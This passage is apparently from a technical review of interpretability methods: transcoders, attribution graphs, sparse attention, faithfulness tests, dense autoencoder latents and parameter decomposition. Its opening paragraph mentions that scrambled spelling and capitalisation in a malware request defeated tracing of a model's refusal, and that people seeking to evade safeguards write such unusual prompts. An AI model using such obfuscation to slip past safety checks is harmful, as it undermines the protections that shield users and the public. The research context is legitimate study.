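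In other cases, the errors leave nearly all of the computation unexplained. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for malware in a prompt with scrambled spelling and capitalization, and it refused. Almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal. The prompt was unlike the CLT's training text. Such edge cases concern Hendrycks and Hiscott because people who want to get past a model's safeguards will deliberately write unusual prompts.

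### Attention is still missing

Every figure so far comes from a replacement model that keeps the original attention layers. A full replacement model runs them as usual, and a local one fixes their attention patterns in advance. Even a CLT that reproduced every MLP output perfectly would therefore explain only part of the model.

In a simple example from Ameisen and colleagues, a passage mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after the word "Aunt". Haiku predicts "Sally", and the attribution graph traces the prediction back to the earlier "Sally". The graph does not show that the model attended to that word because "Aunt" came just before it. Earlier methods had already explained this behaviour, so the newer method explains less in this case.

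Multiple-choice questions have the same problem. Asked when the Second World War ended, Haiku chose option B, 1945. The graph attributed the answer to a latent for text that follows "(b)", but identifying 1945 as the correct option depended on attention, which the graph did not explain. Ameisen and colleagues found many cases in which this gap made their graphs essentially useless. The error nodes may be small in these cases, so a graph with a good replacement score can still omit the important step.

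One way to extend the graphs is to explain the attention patterns themselves. The score that determines how much position $i$ attends to position $j$ is, before normalisation, a product of the two residual streams:

$$s_{ij} = x_i^{\top} W_Q W_K^{\top} x_j$$

If the residual stream at each position is a sum of latents, the attention score is a sum over pairs of latents, one from each position. Researchers could then find, for instance, that a latent for "the current word is Aunt" and another for "the previous word was Aunt" together raised the score. But with 88 latents at each position, each attention head would have 7,744 latent pairs for every pair of positions. Several heads may also share one function, and then no single head's pairs would explain it.

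Another way is to replace the attention layers with sparse ones. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, did this for Leela Chess Zero, a network that can play at grandmaster level without searching ahead. They used transcoders for the MLPs and low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa) for the attention layers. Lorsa consists of a large number of very simple attention heads, only a few of which are active at any position. The activation of head $h$ at position $i$ is

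$$z_i^h = \sum_j A_{ij}^h\,(w_V^h \cdot x_j)$$

Here $A_{ij}^h$ is the head's own attention pattern and $w_V^h$ is the one direction it reads. The head writes a single direction to the output, scaled by $z_i^h$, so it behaves much like a latent. Each term of the sum is the contribution of one square of the board.

Three chess players rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how consistently each part responded to one thing. Transcoder latents averaged 4.15, Lorsa heads 3.73 and ordinary MLP neurons 2.05. The players could not see which squares each Lorsa head drew on, which probably lowered the heads' scores. Lin and colleagues also examined a position in which the network gave an immediate checkmate a probability of only 29% and ranked a pawn capture higher. They traced part of the computation to Lorsa heads that carried information about a supporting bishop to other squares.

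This is encouraging for reductionists, since attention can apparently be divided into parts that people find almost as clear as transcoder latents. But each Lorsa head still calculates its pattern from the whole residual stream, so knowing which squares it draws on does not fully explain why it attends to them. The descriptions are also incomplete. One head was active only on squares the player's own knight could reach, but on just 61% of them. Lin and colleagues could measure this because the rules of chess define which squares a knight can reach, whereas most latents in a language model have no such rule to check against.

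## Does a replacement with the right output compute it in the same way?

A decomposition is mechanistically faithful if it computes the output the same way the original model does. Loss increase does not test this. Just as different sorting algorithms can return identical results, a substitute for an MLP can give nearly the right output by a different computation. The loss increase is then small, but the model's own computation is still unexplained.

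Bushnaq and colleagues describe an extreme case in which every text in the training data has its own made-up component, chosen to give the model's exact output on that text and ignored on all the others. Loss on the training data would not increase, and only one component would be active per text. But the components would form a lookup table, which anyone could build from the model's outputs without looking inside the model, and which would fail on new text. Transcoders can have milder versions of this problem. They are much wider than the MLPs they replace and often use different nonlinear functions, so they can carry out computations that the MLPs could not.

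Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that even a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) with no error on its training data might have learned different mechanisms from the model's and go badly wrong on unfamiliar text. They hope to reduce this risk by training on varied text and by making the CLT match the MLP outputs at every layer, which limits how it can reach the final answer.

### A lookup in place of a rule

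Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, shows how a transcoder can learn a lookup that the original does not contain. The original here is a tiny network that takes the absolute value of each number in a list, which needs two simple neurons per number:

$$|x_i| = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

On random lists, the transcoder learned almost exactly these neurons. Olah then made one list, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots)$, turn up again and again, as about 5% of the data. The transcoder now learned an extra latent that recognises $p$ and outputs $p$:

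$$p \cdot \text{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b)$$

For example, when $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$, the dot product on $p$ is 3, so the latent has an activation of 1 and gives the right answer alone, whereas the rule needs three active latents. But on $(1, 1, 0.5, 0, \ldots)$ the latent gives 0.5 in each of the first three places, and other latents have to make up the difference. The original network does nothing special with $p$, so this latent describes only the transcoder.

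Lookups of this kind need both repeated data and pressure towards sparsity, and in Olah's runs the product of the two determined how much the transcoder memorised. The sparsity pressure that makes a dictionary readable can therefore also make it unfaithful. Language models memorise some repeated passages, and for those a lookup latent would be correct, but the output on a passage looks the same whether or not the language model memorised it.

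Olah's proposed remedy uses the Jacobian, the matrix that records how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. At $p$, the first output of the original network depends only on the first input. With the lookup latent, it depends equally on the first three. Training can penalise this mismatch, and a random vector $v$ (with independent entries of mean 0 and variance 1) makes the penalty cheap to estimate:

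$$\|J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{TC}}\|_F^2 = \mathbb{E}_v\, \|J_{\text{MLP}}\,v - J_{\text{TC}}\,v\|_2^2$$

With this penalty, the lookup latent disappeared, though the latents for the first three numbers still pointed slightly the wrong way. A transcoder can also lower the penalty without matching the model's computation any better, by learning barely active latents with large weights, which change the Jacobian with little loss of sparsity. A perfect match may not be desirable either. If a model spreads one feature over ten neurons that also serve other features, the Jacobian will contain traces of those other features, which a good explanation should leave out. Olah presents all of this as preliminary and asks readers to place low confidence in it.

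SAEs have less of this problem because they describe a model's activations and don't imitate its computation. An awkward description may be hard to use, but Olah argues that it won't mislead anyone about how the model computes.

### Skipped steps

CLTs can be unfaithful in a way that per-layer transcoders cannot, because their latents write to later layers directly. For *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, researchers set the weights of a two-layer network by hand so that it computed

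$$(a \text{ XOR } b) \text{ AND } (c \text{ XOR } d)$$

XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The first layer computes the two XORs, and one neuron in the second layer outputs whether both are true.

The CLT reproduced both layers perfectly on all 16 possible inputs, but under enough sparsity pressure it never activated a latent in the second layer. Eight first-layer latents produced the outputs of both layers, four of them by detecting the four input combinations that make the whole expression true. The original network cannot compute the answer without its second-layer neuron, but no step in the CLT's circuit corresponds to that neuron. Per-layer transcoders trained on the same network kept both steps.

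The usual sparsity penalty encourages such shortcuts. An active latent's penalty scales with the length of the vector formed by joining all its output directions, so a latent that writes with equal strength to $N$ layers is penalized $\sqrt{N}$ times as much as one that writes to a single layer. Separate latents in $N$ layers would together be penalized $N$ times as much. For four layers, the penalty is 2 times the single-layer penalty instead of 4.

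The evidence from real language models is less direct. In a CLT for GPT-2 small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers, while per-layer transcoders trained in a similar way had about the same number in every layer. The researchers traced how Gemma 2 2B completes the MIT software licence, which it has memorised, with the word "sell". The per-layer graph included general latents for lists of present-tense verbs, while the CLT graph looked like a plain lookup from the licence's words. The verb latents seem to be real, since they were active on 11 of 20 other prompts with verb lists and on none of 20 controls. But the researchers concede that the model may use a lookup here, in which case the CLT would be right.

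They suggest penalizing a latent separately for each layer it writes to, or letting it write only to the next few layers, which would also reduce the compute needed for training. They had not tested either systematically. CLTs exist to represent a persistent feature only once, and any such remedy could interfere with this, because a feature that persists through ten layers can look just like a shortcut past them.

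### Disturbing the model and its substitute

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) treats this as a familiar problem in philosophy. Comparing outputs tests only behaviour, so it can distinguish two mechanisms only where they behave differently. A circuit traced in a replacement model explains that replacement first of all. Experiments on the original model give a more independent check, because an unfaithful replacement would tend to predict effects that do not appear.

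On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues removed latents one at a time and measured the effect on later latents in the original model. The size of the effect had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence shown in the attribution graph, so the graphs contain information about the original model.

Ameisen and colleagues also made the same small change in the original model and in the local replacement model. The local replacement model has error nodes that make it match the original exactly until something is changed. One layer later, the resulting changes in activation in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The discrepancy grew over the following layers, and the replacement model became far less accurate on the size of the change than on its direction. They suspect this is partly because the local replacement model doesn't recompute the normalisation factors.

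Larger dictionaries reconstruct activations more accurately, but they did slightly worse on direction and clearly worse on size. This is evidence against treating a falling reconstruction error as growing understanding. Per-layer transcoders scored about as well as CLTs, so either skipped steps do little harm on this test or the CLT's shorter paths make up for that harm.

Shabalin and Piotrowski used Olah's idea to measure how closely the Jacobians of an open set of transcoders match those of Gemma 3 4B's MLPs, using cosine similarity, where 1 is a perfect match. At layer 22 the transcoder scored about 0.3. The latents that nearly copy single neurons scored the same on their own, while all the other latents together scored only about 0.05. These other latents help reconstruct the MLP's output but hardly reflect how that output responds to small changes in the input.

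The score covers only small changes, and Olah's point about shared neurons means that even a good transcoder should score below 1. But superposition would have to distort the Jacobian a great deal to explain a score of 0.05. In two open CLTs, Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that the more a latent wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. They take this as a preliminary sign that the connections across layers are unfaithful.

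### Changing what the substitutes read

Bushnaq and colleagues devised a test that doesn't require knowing the true mechanism. They replaced all four MLPs of their 67-million-parameter model at once and varied the input to each substitute. In the error-propagating mode, each substitute receives the residual stream with any errors introduced by earlier substitutes. In the clean-input mode, each receives the residual stream that the original model would have computed. A faithful copy of an MLP should perform about equally well in both modes.

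They trained per-layer transcoders in each mode, with 8, 16 or 32 active latents per layer, to minimise the KL divergence between the resulting predictions and the original ones. They also trained their parameter decomposition, which splits the weight matrices into simple pieces, on the output. The table shows how much each raised the model's loss.

| Substitutes | Tested with errors passed on | Tested on clean inputs |
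|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained with errors passed on | 0.32 at best | 1.6 to 2.2 |
| Transcoders trained on clean inputs | 2.9 to 3.5 | 0.18 at best |
| Parameter decomposition | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

A rise in loss of 2.9 to 3.5 nats divides the typical probability of the right token by 18 to 33. The transcoders that look best in the table, at 0.18, are among those that severely degrade the model's predictions when the input mode changes. CLTs showed the same pattern.

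Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the transcoders had learned to compensate for one another's errors. For example, if the first transcoder makes a signal 10% too weak, the second can learn to amplify its input by 11%. This corrects the final output, but the MLP it replaces doesn't amplify the signal in this way, and the second transcoder overshoots when it receives the signal at full strength. The loss of 1.6 to 2.2 on clean inputs is strong evidence for this conclusion, because the real MLPs receive those inputs and an accurate copy should handle them best.

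The opposite failure could have a more ordinary cause. Transcoders trained on clean inputs were not trained on distorted ones, and errors build up from layer to layer even without any compensation. In a further experiment, each transcoder was trained with the other three MLPs intact. Replacing one layer with these transcoders raised the loss by 0.13 to 0.19, and replacing all four raised it by 0.56 to 0.99, roughly the sum of four single-layer increases or a little more. Transcoders trained jointly on clean inputs raised the loss about three times as much or more, so accumulated error alone probably doesn't explain the failure.

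Parameter decomposition was stable, but transcoders trained for clean inputs did better on them, reaching about 0.23 with 16 active latents, compared with 0.42 for the decomposition. Bushnaq and colleagues regard this as an expected drawback of faithfulness, since a substitute that has adapted to one pattern of errors should outperform one that hasn't.

Bushnaq and colleagues tested their own method on one small model, and the comparison favours it in one respect. Its training switches off random selections of parts in random selections of weight matrices, which covers conditions similar to both tests, while the transcoders' training covers only one. They give this as one reason for the stability. Their deeper reason is that the decomposition uses pieces of the original weights and the model's own nonlinear functions. The experiment can't separate the effects of the two. Transcoders trained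 on random mixtures of original and replaced layers would be a fairer comparison.

A result in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) suggests that such training would help. The paper adds a "bridging loss" to the adapters' training, which helps their outputs work with the layers that follow. Without it, the error in the model's internal activations stayed very low, but the KL divergence rose when transcoder layers replaced parts of the model, especially the final layers. Some of the brittleness may therefore come from the training method rather than from transcoders themselves.

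The decomposition also isn't fully faithful by its makers' own definition. They require the important parts to give the same output whatever happens to the rest. This rules out the lookup table, because its supposedly unused components would interfere if switched on. When an optimiser searched for the most damaging way to switch off unimportant parts, the KL divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps and 40.2 after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a useful decomposition has to survive every such attack, but they don't know how much robustness is enough.

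### Reproducing the model's mistakes

A faithful explanation should also reproduce the model's wrong answers. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* on circuits built from the model's architectural parts, such as attention heads and the connections between components. The newer methods instead use transcoder latents or pieces from parameter decomposition, so the results apply to them only by analogy.

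In one task, GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the park, and John gave a bone to", where the right answer is "Mary". The model chose the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 prompts. A circuit that always chose the right name would therefore agree with the model 99.1% of the time while explaining none of its mistakes. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring agreement separately on the prompts the model gets right and those it gets wrong.

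A well-known circuit of 26 attention heads, found by hand, scored 0.956 on a standard measure of faithfulness, where 1 means that it favours the right name as strongly as the model does. But it reproduced only 15% of the model's mistakes. An automated method called ACDC removes connections as long as the model's output distribution barely changes, as measured by KL divergence. In one experiment, its circuits agreed with the model on 98.7% of the prompts the model answered correctly but only 9.3% of those it got wrong. So even a measure that compares full predictions didn't ensure that the circuits reproduced the model's mistakes.

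Giving the mistakes half the total weight during the search raised agreement on them to 37.0%, but agreement on correct answers fell to 91.0%. A search on equal numbers of right and wrong answers gave 44.2% agreement on mistakes and 91.4% on correct answers. Other adjustments did no better than shifting the circuit's output towards the wrong name.

Restoring parts of the model worked much better. Zhang and colleagues added 63 outputs of attention heads at particular positions to the hand-built circuit. The circuit then reproduced 75.1% of the model's mistakes on new prompts, up from 14.2%, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.4 percentage points. Adding random outputs of the same kind reproduced at most 41% of the mistakes.

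Many of the newly reproduced mistakes came from the influence of the object being given, which the original circuit had left out. The object should not affect who receives it, but when the researchers replaced it in the input to the added heads, for example "bone" with "snack", 107 of the 137 mistakes turned into correct answers. The circuit had to grow to more than three times its size to explain under 1% of the answers, which fits Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument about edge cases.

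Models tend to make mistakes when two answers are nearly tied, which is also when a circuit's answer is most likely to differ from the model's. When Zhang and colleagues compared mistakes with correct answers that were equally close to a tie, the gap shrank or vanished on some multiple-choice questions, but it remained in every circuit they tested on the task with names. On a Python code task, one circuit reproduced mistakes slightly more often than correct answers.

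### How far to trust a smaller loss increase

A large loss increase is reliable evidence of a residue, because a faithful decomposition would have preserved the output. A small increase is much weaker evidence that the residue is small, because compensation, lookups and skipped steps can all reduce the loss increase without explaining any more of the model. The loss increase is therefore best read as a lower limit on the residue.

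How much weaker this evidence is depends on the training. When each transcoder is trained only to copy its own MLP, it isn't rewarded for correcting another layer's errors, so a smaller loss increase probably does mean a better copy, at least on text like the training data. When several substitutes are trained together on the final output, the same improvement may come from substitutes compensating for one another's errors. In the four-layer model, the ranking of transcoders and parameter decomposition on clean inputs reversed once the transcoders' inputs included one another's errors. A fall in loss increase from 0.42 to 0.18 therefore doesn't by itself show that the residue has shrunk. It becomes much better evidence if it holds when the input mode changes, and if the substitute also reproduces the model's mistakes and its responses to disturbance.

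## Do latents that are active on most inputs mark structure that cannot be reduced?

A dictionary can leave part of a model unexplained even where it makes no error, if nobody can tell what some of its latents mean. The most frequently active latents tend to be among the hardest to interpret. They might reflect structure in the model that doesn't break down into sparse parts.

Sparse methods rely on each latent being active on few inputs. A model can use a single number for both French and dogs only because French texts about dogs are uncommon, and a feature present on every token would interfere with every other feature that shared its direction. Michaud and colleagues formally assume that each feature is present on only a small fraction of the data. In an SAE with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 100, the average latent is active on 0.6% of tokens, but some are active on 10% to 50%.

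Researchers at first treated these dense latents as faults. Anthropic's team often assumed that they were noise. According to Goodfire's *understanding and steering llama 3*, concern about them was one reason for choosing an older SAE design. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues explain in *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs* why a penalty on L0 doesn't prevent them. If latent $i$ is active on a share $r_i$ of tokens, then

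$$L0 = \sum_{i=1}^{M} r_i = M\,\bar{r}$$

The penalty depends only on the mean rate $\bar{r}$, so ten latents that are active on half of all tokens add as much to it as 5,000 latents that are active on one token in a thousand. Smith and colleagues therefore added a term that grows with the square of each rate. In SAEs with 131,000 latents for Gemma 2 9B, this removed most of the dense latents and made the reconstruction only slightly worse.

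Smith and colleagues weren't sure that the new penalty was an improvement, because it might just split each dense latent into several rarer ones that are equally hard to interpret. A commenter objected that dense latents could be the axes of a dense subspace, or of a common feature with several dimensions, and that splitting them would then make the latents match the model's own features less closely. Smith and colleagues agreed that something like this was plausible.

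### Where dense latents come from

In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested whether dense latents are an artifact of SAE training or reflect structure in the model's activations. They call a latent dense if it is active on more than 10% of tokens. They took an SAE for the last layer of Gemma 2 2B and set the component of every activation that lay in the span of its dense latents to zero. Then they trained a new SAE on what remained. As a control, they did the same with an equal number of latents that weren't dense.

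The new SAE had far fewer dense latents than the original or the control, with dictionaries of both 16,384 and 32,768 latents. If the training procedure produced dense latents regardless of the data, new ones should have appeared, so the cause seems to lie in the activations. However, the experiment doesn't show that the model uses this subspace, because any direction along which activations vary on most tokens could give rise to dense latents.

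An earlier workshop paper, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found that SAEs trained from different random seeds have dense latents that span the same subspace but point in different directions within it. This is expected, because training for sparsity discourages a latent from mixing two rare features, since the mixture is active more often than either feature alone. But if two features are present on almost every token, mixing them makes the latents no less sparse, so the SAE can settle on any combination. Sun and colleagues warn that their dense latents may span the model's true dense features without lining up with them, which would make each latent hard to interpret even if the features were simple.

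Most dense latents also come in opposite pairs. With $e_i$ for a latent's encoder direction and $d_i$ for its decoder direction, Sun and colleagues gave each latent the score

$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i}\; \cos(e_i, e_j)\,\cos(d_i, d_j)$$

In practice, the score approaches 1 only if another latent both reads and writes in nearly the opposite direction. Most latents that were active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. Latents can't go below zero, so an SAE needs two of them to represent a single number that can be positive or negative. If the latents in a pair are each active on 40% of tokens, and never on the same ones, they represent one quantity that is nonzero on 80% of tokens.

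Anthropic found no such pairs among the densest latents of the 30-million-latent CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku. A CLT describes transformations rather than positions in a space, so there is no particular reason to expect such pairs in it. The researchers could suggest plausible meanings for six of the ten densest latents, including content words, newlines and commas. They had expected such a large dictionary to split dense latents into sparser ones. Because these ten had remained dense, they suspected that all of them had some interpretable role.

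### What dense latents do

Sun and colleagues sorted the dense latents of Gemma 2 2B into six groups, with an automated test for each.

| Group | What the latents track | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the text, paragraph or sentence | Rank correlation with that distance above 0.4 in size |
| Context binding | The topic under discussion | Steering changes the topic as predicted in over 75% of changed outputs |
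| Nullspace | Directions with little direct effect on the next token | Over 20% of the encoder direction lies in the ten weakest output directions |
| Alphabet | First letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 most promoted or most suppressed tokens share a letter |
| Meaningful words | Whether the token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb | Predictive score above 0.75, where 0.5 is chance |
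| Principal component | The direction of greatest variance | Cosine similarity above 0.75 |

Some of these are things a model would need all the time. For example, knowing how long a sentence has been running helps to predict a full stop. The paragraph latents also ignored line breaks that the researchers inserted purely as formatting, so they appear to track real paragraphs.

The nullspace group made up 40% of the dense latents at the last layer. Some of these latents affect the entropy of the output, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability over possible tokens. Removing one pair's direction lowered the entropy, and the effect shrank when Sun and colleagues froze the normalisation factor. This is probably because a large value in a direction with little direct effect on the output lengthens the whole vector, so normalisation shrinks everything else and the prediction becomes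 less certain. Other latents in the group had almost no effect on entropy, and their function is unknown.

The context-binding latents are stranger because they seem to mark different topics in different texts. One pair in layer 12 separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues steered the model along such directions and used a second language model to judge whether the continuation matched the topic that the latent had marked earlier. For the best pairs, the second model rated 2% to 5% of cases unclear when given examples from the same text, but 53% to 80% when the examples came from other texts. The latents may work like a register that holds whichever topic is current. This would support Lewis Smith's rejection of the claim that each direction has one fixed meaning. But Sun and colleagues can't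 rule out that the latents have a constant but very abstract meaning that nobody has recognised.

Fewer than half of the dense latents have been explained so far. Even that share may be overstated, because the principal-component group has a geometric description but no known meaning, and the cutoffs in the table were chosen for illustration. The work also concentrates on one model and one collection of SAEs.

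### Two parts of an attention layer

Dense parts also appear when researchers decompose a model's weights. Bushnaq and colleagues split each weight matrix of their four-layer model into rank-one pieces called subcomponents, and trained a score called causal importance to estimate how necessary each subcomponent is at each token. In the second layer, one subcomponent of the query matrix is causally important on 96.7% of tokens, and one of the key matrix on 99.8%.

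Queries and keys determine how much one position attends to another. For a single attention head, the score between positions $i$ and $j$ is a sum over pairs of subcomponents:

$$s_{ij} = \sum_{c,\,c'} (v_c \cdot x_i)\,\big(u_c^{\top} R_{i-j}\, u_{c'}\big)\,(v_{c'} \cdot x_j)$$

Here $c$ runs over query subcomponents and $c'$ over key subcomponents. Each subcomponent reads the residual stream along a direction $v$ and writes along a direction $u$, and the matrix $R_{i-j}$ encodes the distance between positions $i$ and $j$. The middle factor depends only on the weights and this distance. For the two dense subcomponents, this factor is strongly positive at short distances and weak or negative at long ones in several heads. You would expect this pattern if these subcomponents directed attention to recent tokens.

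Bushnaq and colleagues then removed query subcomponents one at a time. Removing the dense one sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that normally had a lot of it, while removing any of the others made no visible difference. The dense subcomponent also has the largest weights, and most of the others are rarely active, so some of this contrast is to be expected. In a more specific test, removing only the dense pair's contribution to the attention score on individual prompts also eliminated the attention to recent tokens. Together with the weights, this result makes a good case for their interpretation, though only in one small model.

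The same query subcomponent also pairs with a key subcomponent that is causally important on 16% of tokens and responds mainly to punctuation, brackets and line breaks. This pair seems to direct attention to earlier boundaries in the text, at distances that vary between heads. A dense subcomponent can therefore serve several functions, depending on which sparser subcomponent it interacts with.

Training penalized each use of a subcomponent more heavily if that subcomponent was used often, which favored splitting any dense subcomponent made of several rarer mechanisms. These two were not split. They are also very simple, since each needs only 1,536 numbers, compared with 589,824 for the full matrix. It is less clear what the model does with the information it collects from recent tokens. The heads appear to read largely different information, but the evidence for this is weak.

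### Circles and curves

Other structure fits single directions badly even when it is rare. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, call a feature with several dimensions irreducible if it doesn't split into lower-dimensional features that are independent or never occur together. They found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle, and the months too. In an idealised version, day $d$ sits at

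$$\left(\cos\tfrac{2\pi d}{7},\; \sin\tfrac{2\pi d}{7}\right)$$

Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B represent the days of the week as points on a circle, and they use the circle to work out which day comes a given number of days later. Neither coordinate alone identifies the day, but moving two days ahead is a rotation by two sevenths of a turn. So a feature can be irreducible by this definition and still have a very short description.

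Engels and his co-authors also reported that the circles reflect a continuous notion of time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, dispute this for weekdays. When they moved activations around the circle at constant speed in an early layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the model's behaviour changed in steps, slowly near each day and quickly between days. Clock times shifted a weekday's position by at most 6.3 degrees, about as much as phrases such as "very rainy" did, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart.

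They also asked the model to predict an hour, with prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the weekday halfway to the next or previous day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02. An equally large push in a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours. Uncertainty between two days moved activations inwards along one day's spoke, so it didn't fill the gaps either.

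Gupta and colleagues conclude that the weekday circle behaves more like seven separate states. If they are right, weekdays are close to being a reducible feature, because no two of the states occur together, and a dictionary with one latent per day might lose little. But part of the stepped pattern comes from the model's output scores for the weekday names. Weekdays are also discrete, so the result may not carry over to a continuous feature like colour.

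A dictionary can represent a curved feature in two ways, according to Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*. It can use a small group of latents whose directions span the whole curve, or it can tile the curve with latents that each cover a short stretch. Michaud and colleagues calculated what tiling could cost. Suppose the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature falls as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and the loss on a feature with $n$ latents falls as $n^{-\beta}$. If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of features that an SAE finds grows in proportion to its size $N$. If $\beta$ is smaller, the number is

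$$D(N) \propto N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, both within the range of rough estimates, doubling the dictionary size increases the number of features found by only 62%. In one simulation, a single common curved feature took up so many latents that an SAE with 100 million latents found just 3 million features. The features it missed would stay in the residue, even if they were simple.

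Real SAEs may avoid this. The estimate for $\beta$ comes from artificial spheres, on which the feature's strength is constant. When Michaud and colleagues let the strength vary, as it does in real models, extra latents stopped helping after about two per dimension, probably one for each sign. In the SAEs they checked for Gemma 2 2B, few latents had the near-identical neighbours that tiling would produce.

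Sun and colleagues also found two latents per dimension, pointing in opposite directions, among dense latents. A multidimensional feature present in most text could therefore appear as several pairs of dense latents, as the commenter on Smith and colleagues' work suggested. This is only a guess for the dense latents that still lack an explanation.

### A separate channel for dense structure

If some structure is dense by nature, a dictionary could handle it separately. Sun and colleagues propose SAEs that reserve some of their capacity for dense subspaces. The simplest version would add a low-rank linear path to the usual reconstruction:

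$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + A B\,x + b$$

The matrix $B$ reads a few numbers from the activation at every token, and $A$ writes them back.

A model of activations in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) shows why this might help. It adds one stable direction to random variation spread over many others, and sparsity tends to keep the stable part and suppress the variation. Suppose the stable part has size 1 and the variation has the same total squared length, spread over 100 directions. The variation then typically has size 0.1 in each direction. Latents that respond only above 0.3 would miss nearly all of the variation, which is half of the total squared length. It would end up in the residue rather than in dense latents, whereas a channel with 100 numbers could carry all of it.

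There seems to be no direct test of such an SAE from 2026. The skip path in transcoders is similar, but its matrix isn't restricted to low rank. Chen, Engels and Tegmark (*Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, 2025) made low-rank changes to the language model itself so that it worked better with an existing SAE. This cut the loss increase from inserting the SAE by 30% to 55%. But the SAE then describes a slightly different model, and the result doesn't show that the missing structure was dense.

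Like the skip path, a dense channel could reduce the residue without explaining anything, since a channel that reads enough numbers can copy the activation exactly. Smith and colleagues describe a similar extreme case, in which one group of latents reconstructs the entire input and all the others detect particular two-word phrases. Enough phrase latents would make the average interpretability score excellent, so Smith and colleagues recommend weighting each latent's score by how often it is active.

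### Dense, complicated or irreducible

Three claims are easy to confuse: that a part is not sparse, that it has no short description, and that it can't be reduced to anything simpler.

To show that a part is not sparse, researchers need to count how often it is active and check that the result doesn't depend on the decomposition method. The evidence that some parts are not sparse is strong. Dense latents appear in several kinds of SAE and in a very large CLT, and Bushnaq and colleagues found dense parts in the weights even though their training discouraged such parts.

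Showing that a part has no short description takes much more evidence. Every short description would have to predict the part's activity or its effects badly, and failing to find a good one is only weak evidence of that. A latent that is active on most inputs can still have a short description. For example, it could track each token's distance from the start of its sentence. The context-binding latents are a better candidate because a list of everything they have stood for would be endless, although "marks the current topic" is a short rule that covers them. An account of how the model assigns topics to directions is still missing.

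A part is irreducible, in the sense that would trouble a reductionist, if no set of simpler parts in the activations or the weights could reproduce what it does. None of these findings shows that such a part exists. The weekday circle doesn't split into independent directions, but two coordinates or seven states describe it well. A rank-one subcomponent can't be split into pieces of lower rank, but only because it is already about as simple as a piece of a matrix can be, and reductionists hope to find parts like that. The unexplained dense latents might still include an irreducible part, though Sun and colleagues suspect that some of them are noisy mixtures of sparse features, which a better dictionary could separate.

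## How does parameter decomposition split up a model's weights?

SAEs, transcoders and CLTs learn dictionaries from a model's activations, which are the results of its computation. Parameter decomposition instead splits up the weights that produce those activations. Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the recent versions of the method, hopes to use it to find the "atoms" of neural network computation, an openly reductionist goal.

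A weight matrix $W$ turns an input vector $x$ into $Wx$. If $W = P_1 + P_2$, the result is $P_1x + P_2x$. When $x$ is at right angles to every row of $P_2$, $P_2x$ is zero, and the model gives the same output without $P_2$. A part can also be unnecessary because a later step erases its effect, as when a ReLU sets negative values to zero. Parameter decomposition tries to divide the weights so that most parts are unnecessary on any given input.

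Any combination of the parts gives weights that fit the original architecture, so the method has fewer ways than a transcoder to introduce computations that the model doesn't perform.

There are infinitely many ways to write a matrix as a sum, so the method needs further conditions. Bushnaq and colleagues ask for four things:

- The parts add up to the original weights.
- The model needs as few parts as possible on any one input.
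- Anyone can remove the parts that an input doesn't need, fully or partly and in any combination, without changing the output.
- Each part is as simple as possible.

The parts have to be simple, or the whole model could count as a single part that every input needs. They also have to add up to the weights, because otherwise they could have nothing to do with how the model works. It is less obvious why it has to be possible to remove unneeded parts in any combination, and most changes to the method since 2025 have been attempts to meet that condition.

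### Whole sets of weights as parts

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced the earliest version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). Each part was a complete set of weights for the whole model. For every input, they used gradients to estimate how much each part contributed to the output, and kept only the $k$ parts with the highest estimates. They then trained the parts to minimise

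$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{minimality}} = D\big(f(x \mid \theta^*),\; f(x \mid \kappa(x))\big)$$

Here $f(x \mid \theta^*)$ is the output with the original weights $\theta^*$, $\kappa(x)$ is the sum of the $k$ selected parts, and $D$ measures the difference between two outputs. Another penalty kept the selected parts simple by lowering their total rank. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions its outputs can span.

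APD recovered known mechanisms in three kinds of toy model. Apollo Research, the AI safety organisation that announced the method, describes these as models of superposition, compressed computation and representations spread across layers. The superposition model encodes five inputs, of which usually only a few are active, as two numbers and then reconstructs all five. The encoding matrix has five columns, one per input, which point to the corners of a pentagon. Each input uses only its own column, so the correct decomposition has five parts with one column each, even though the matrix has a rank of only two.

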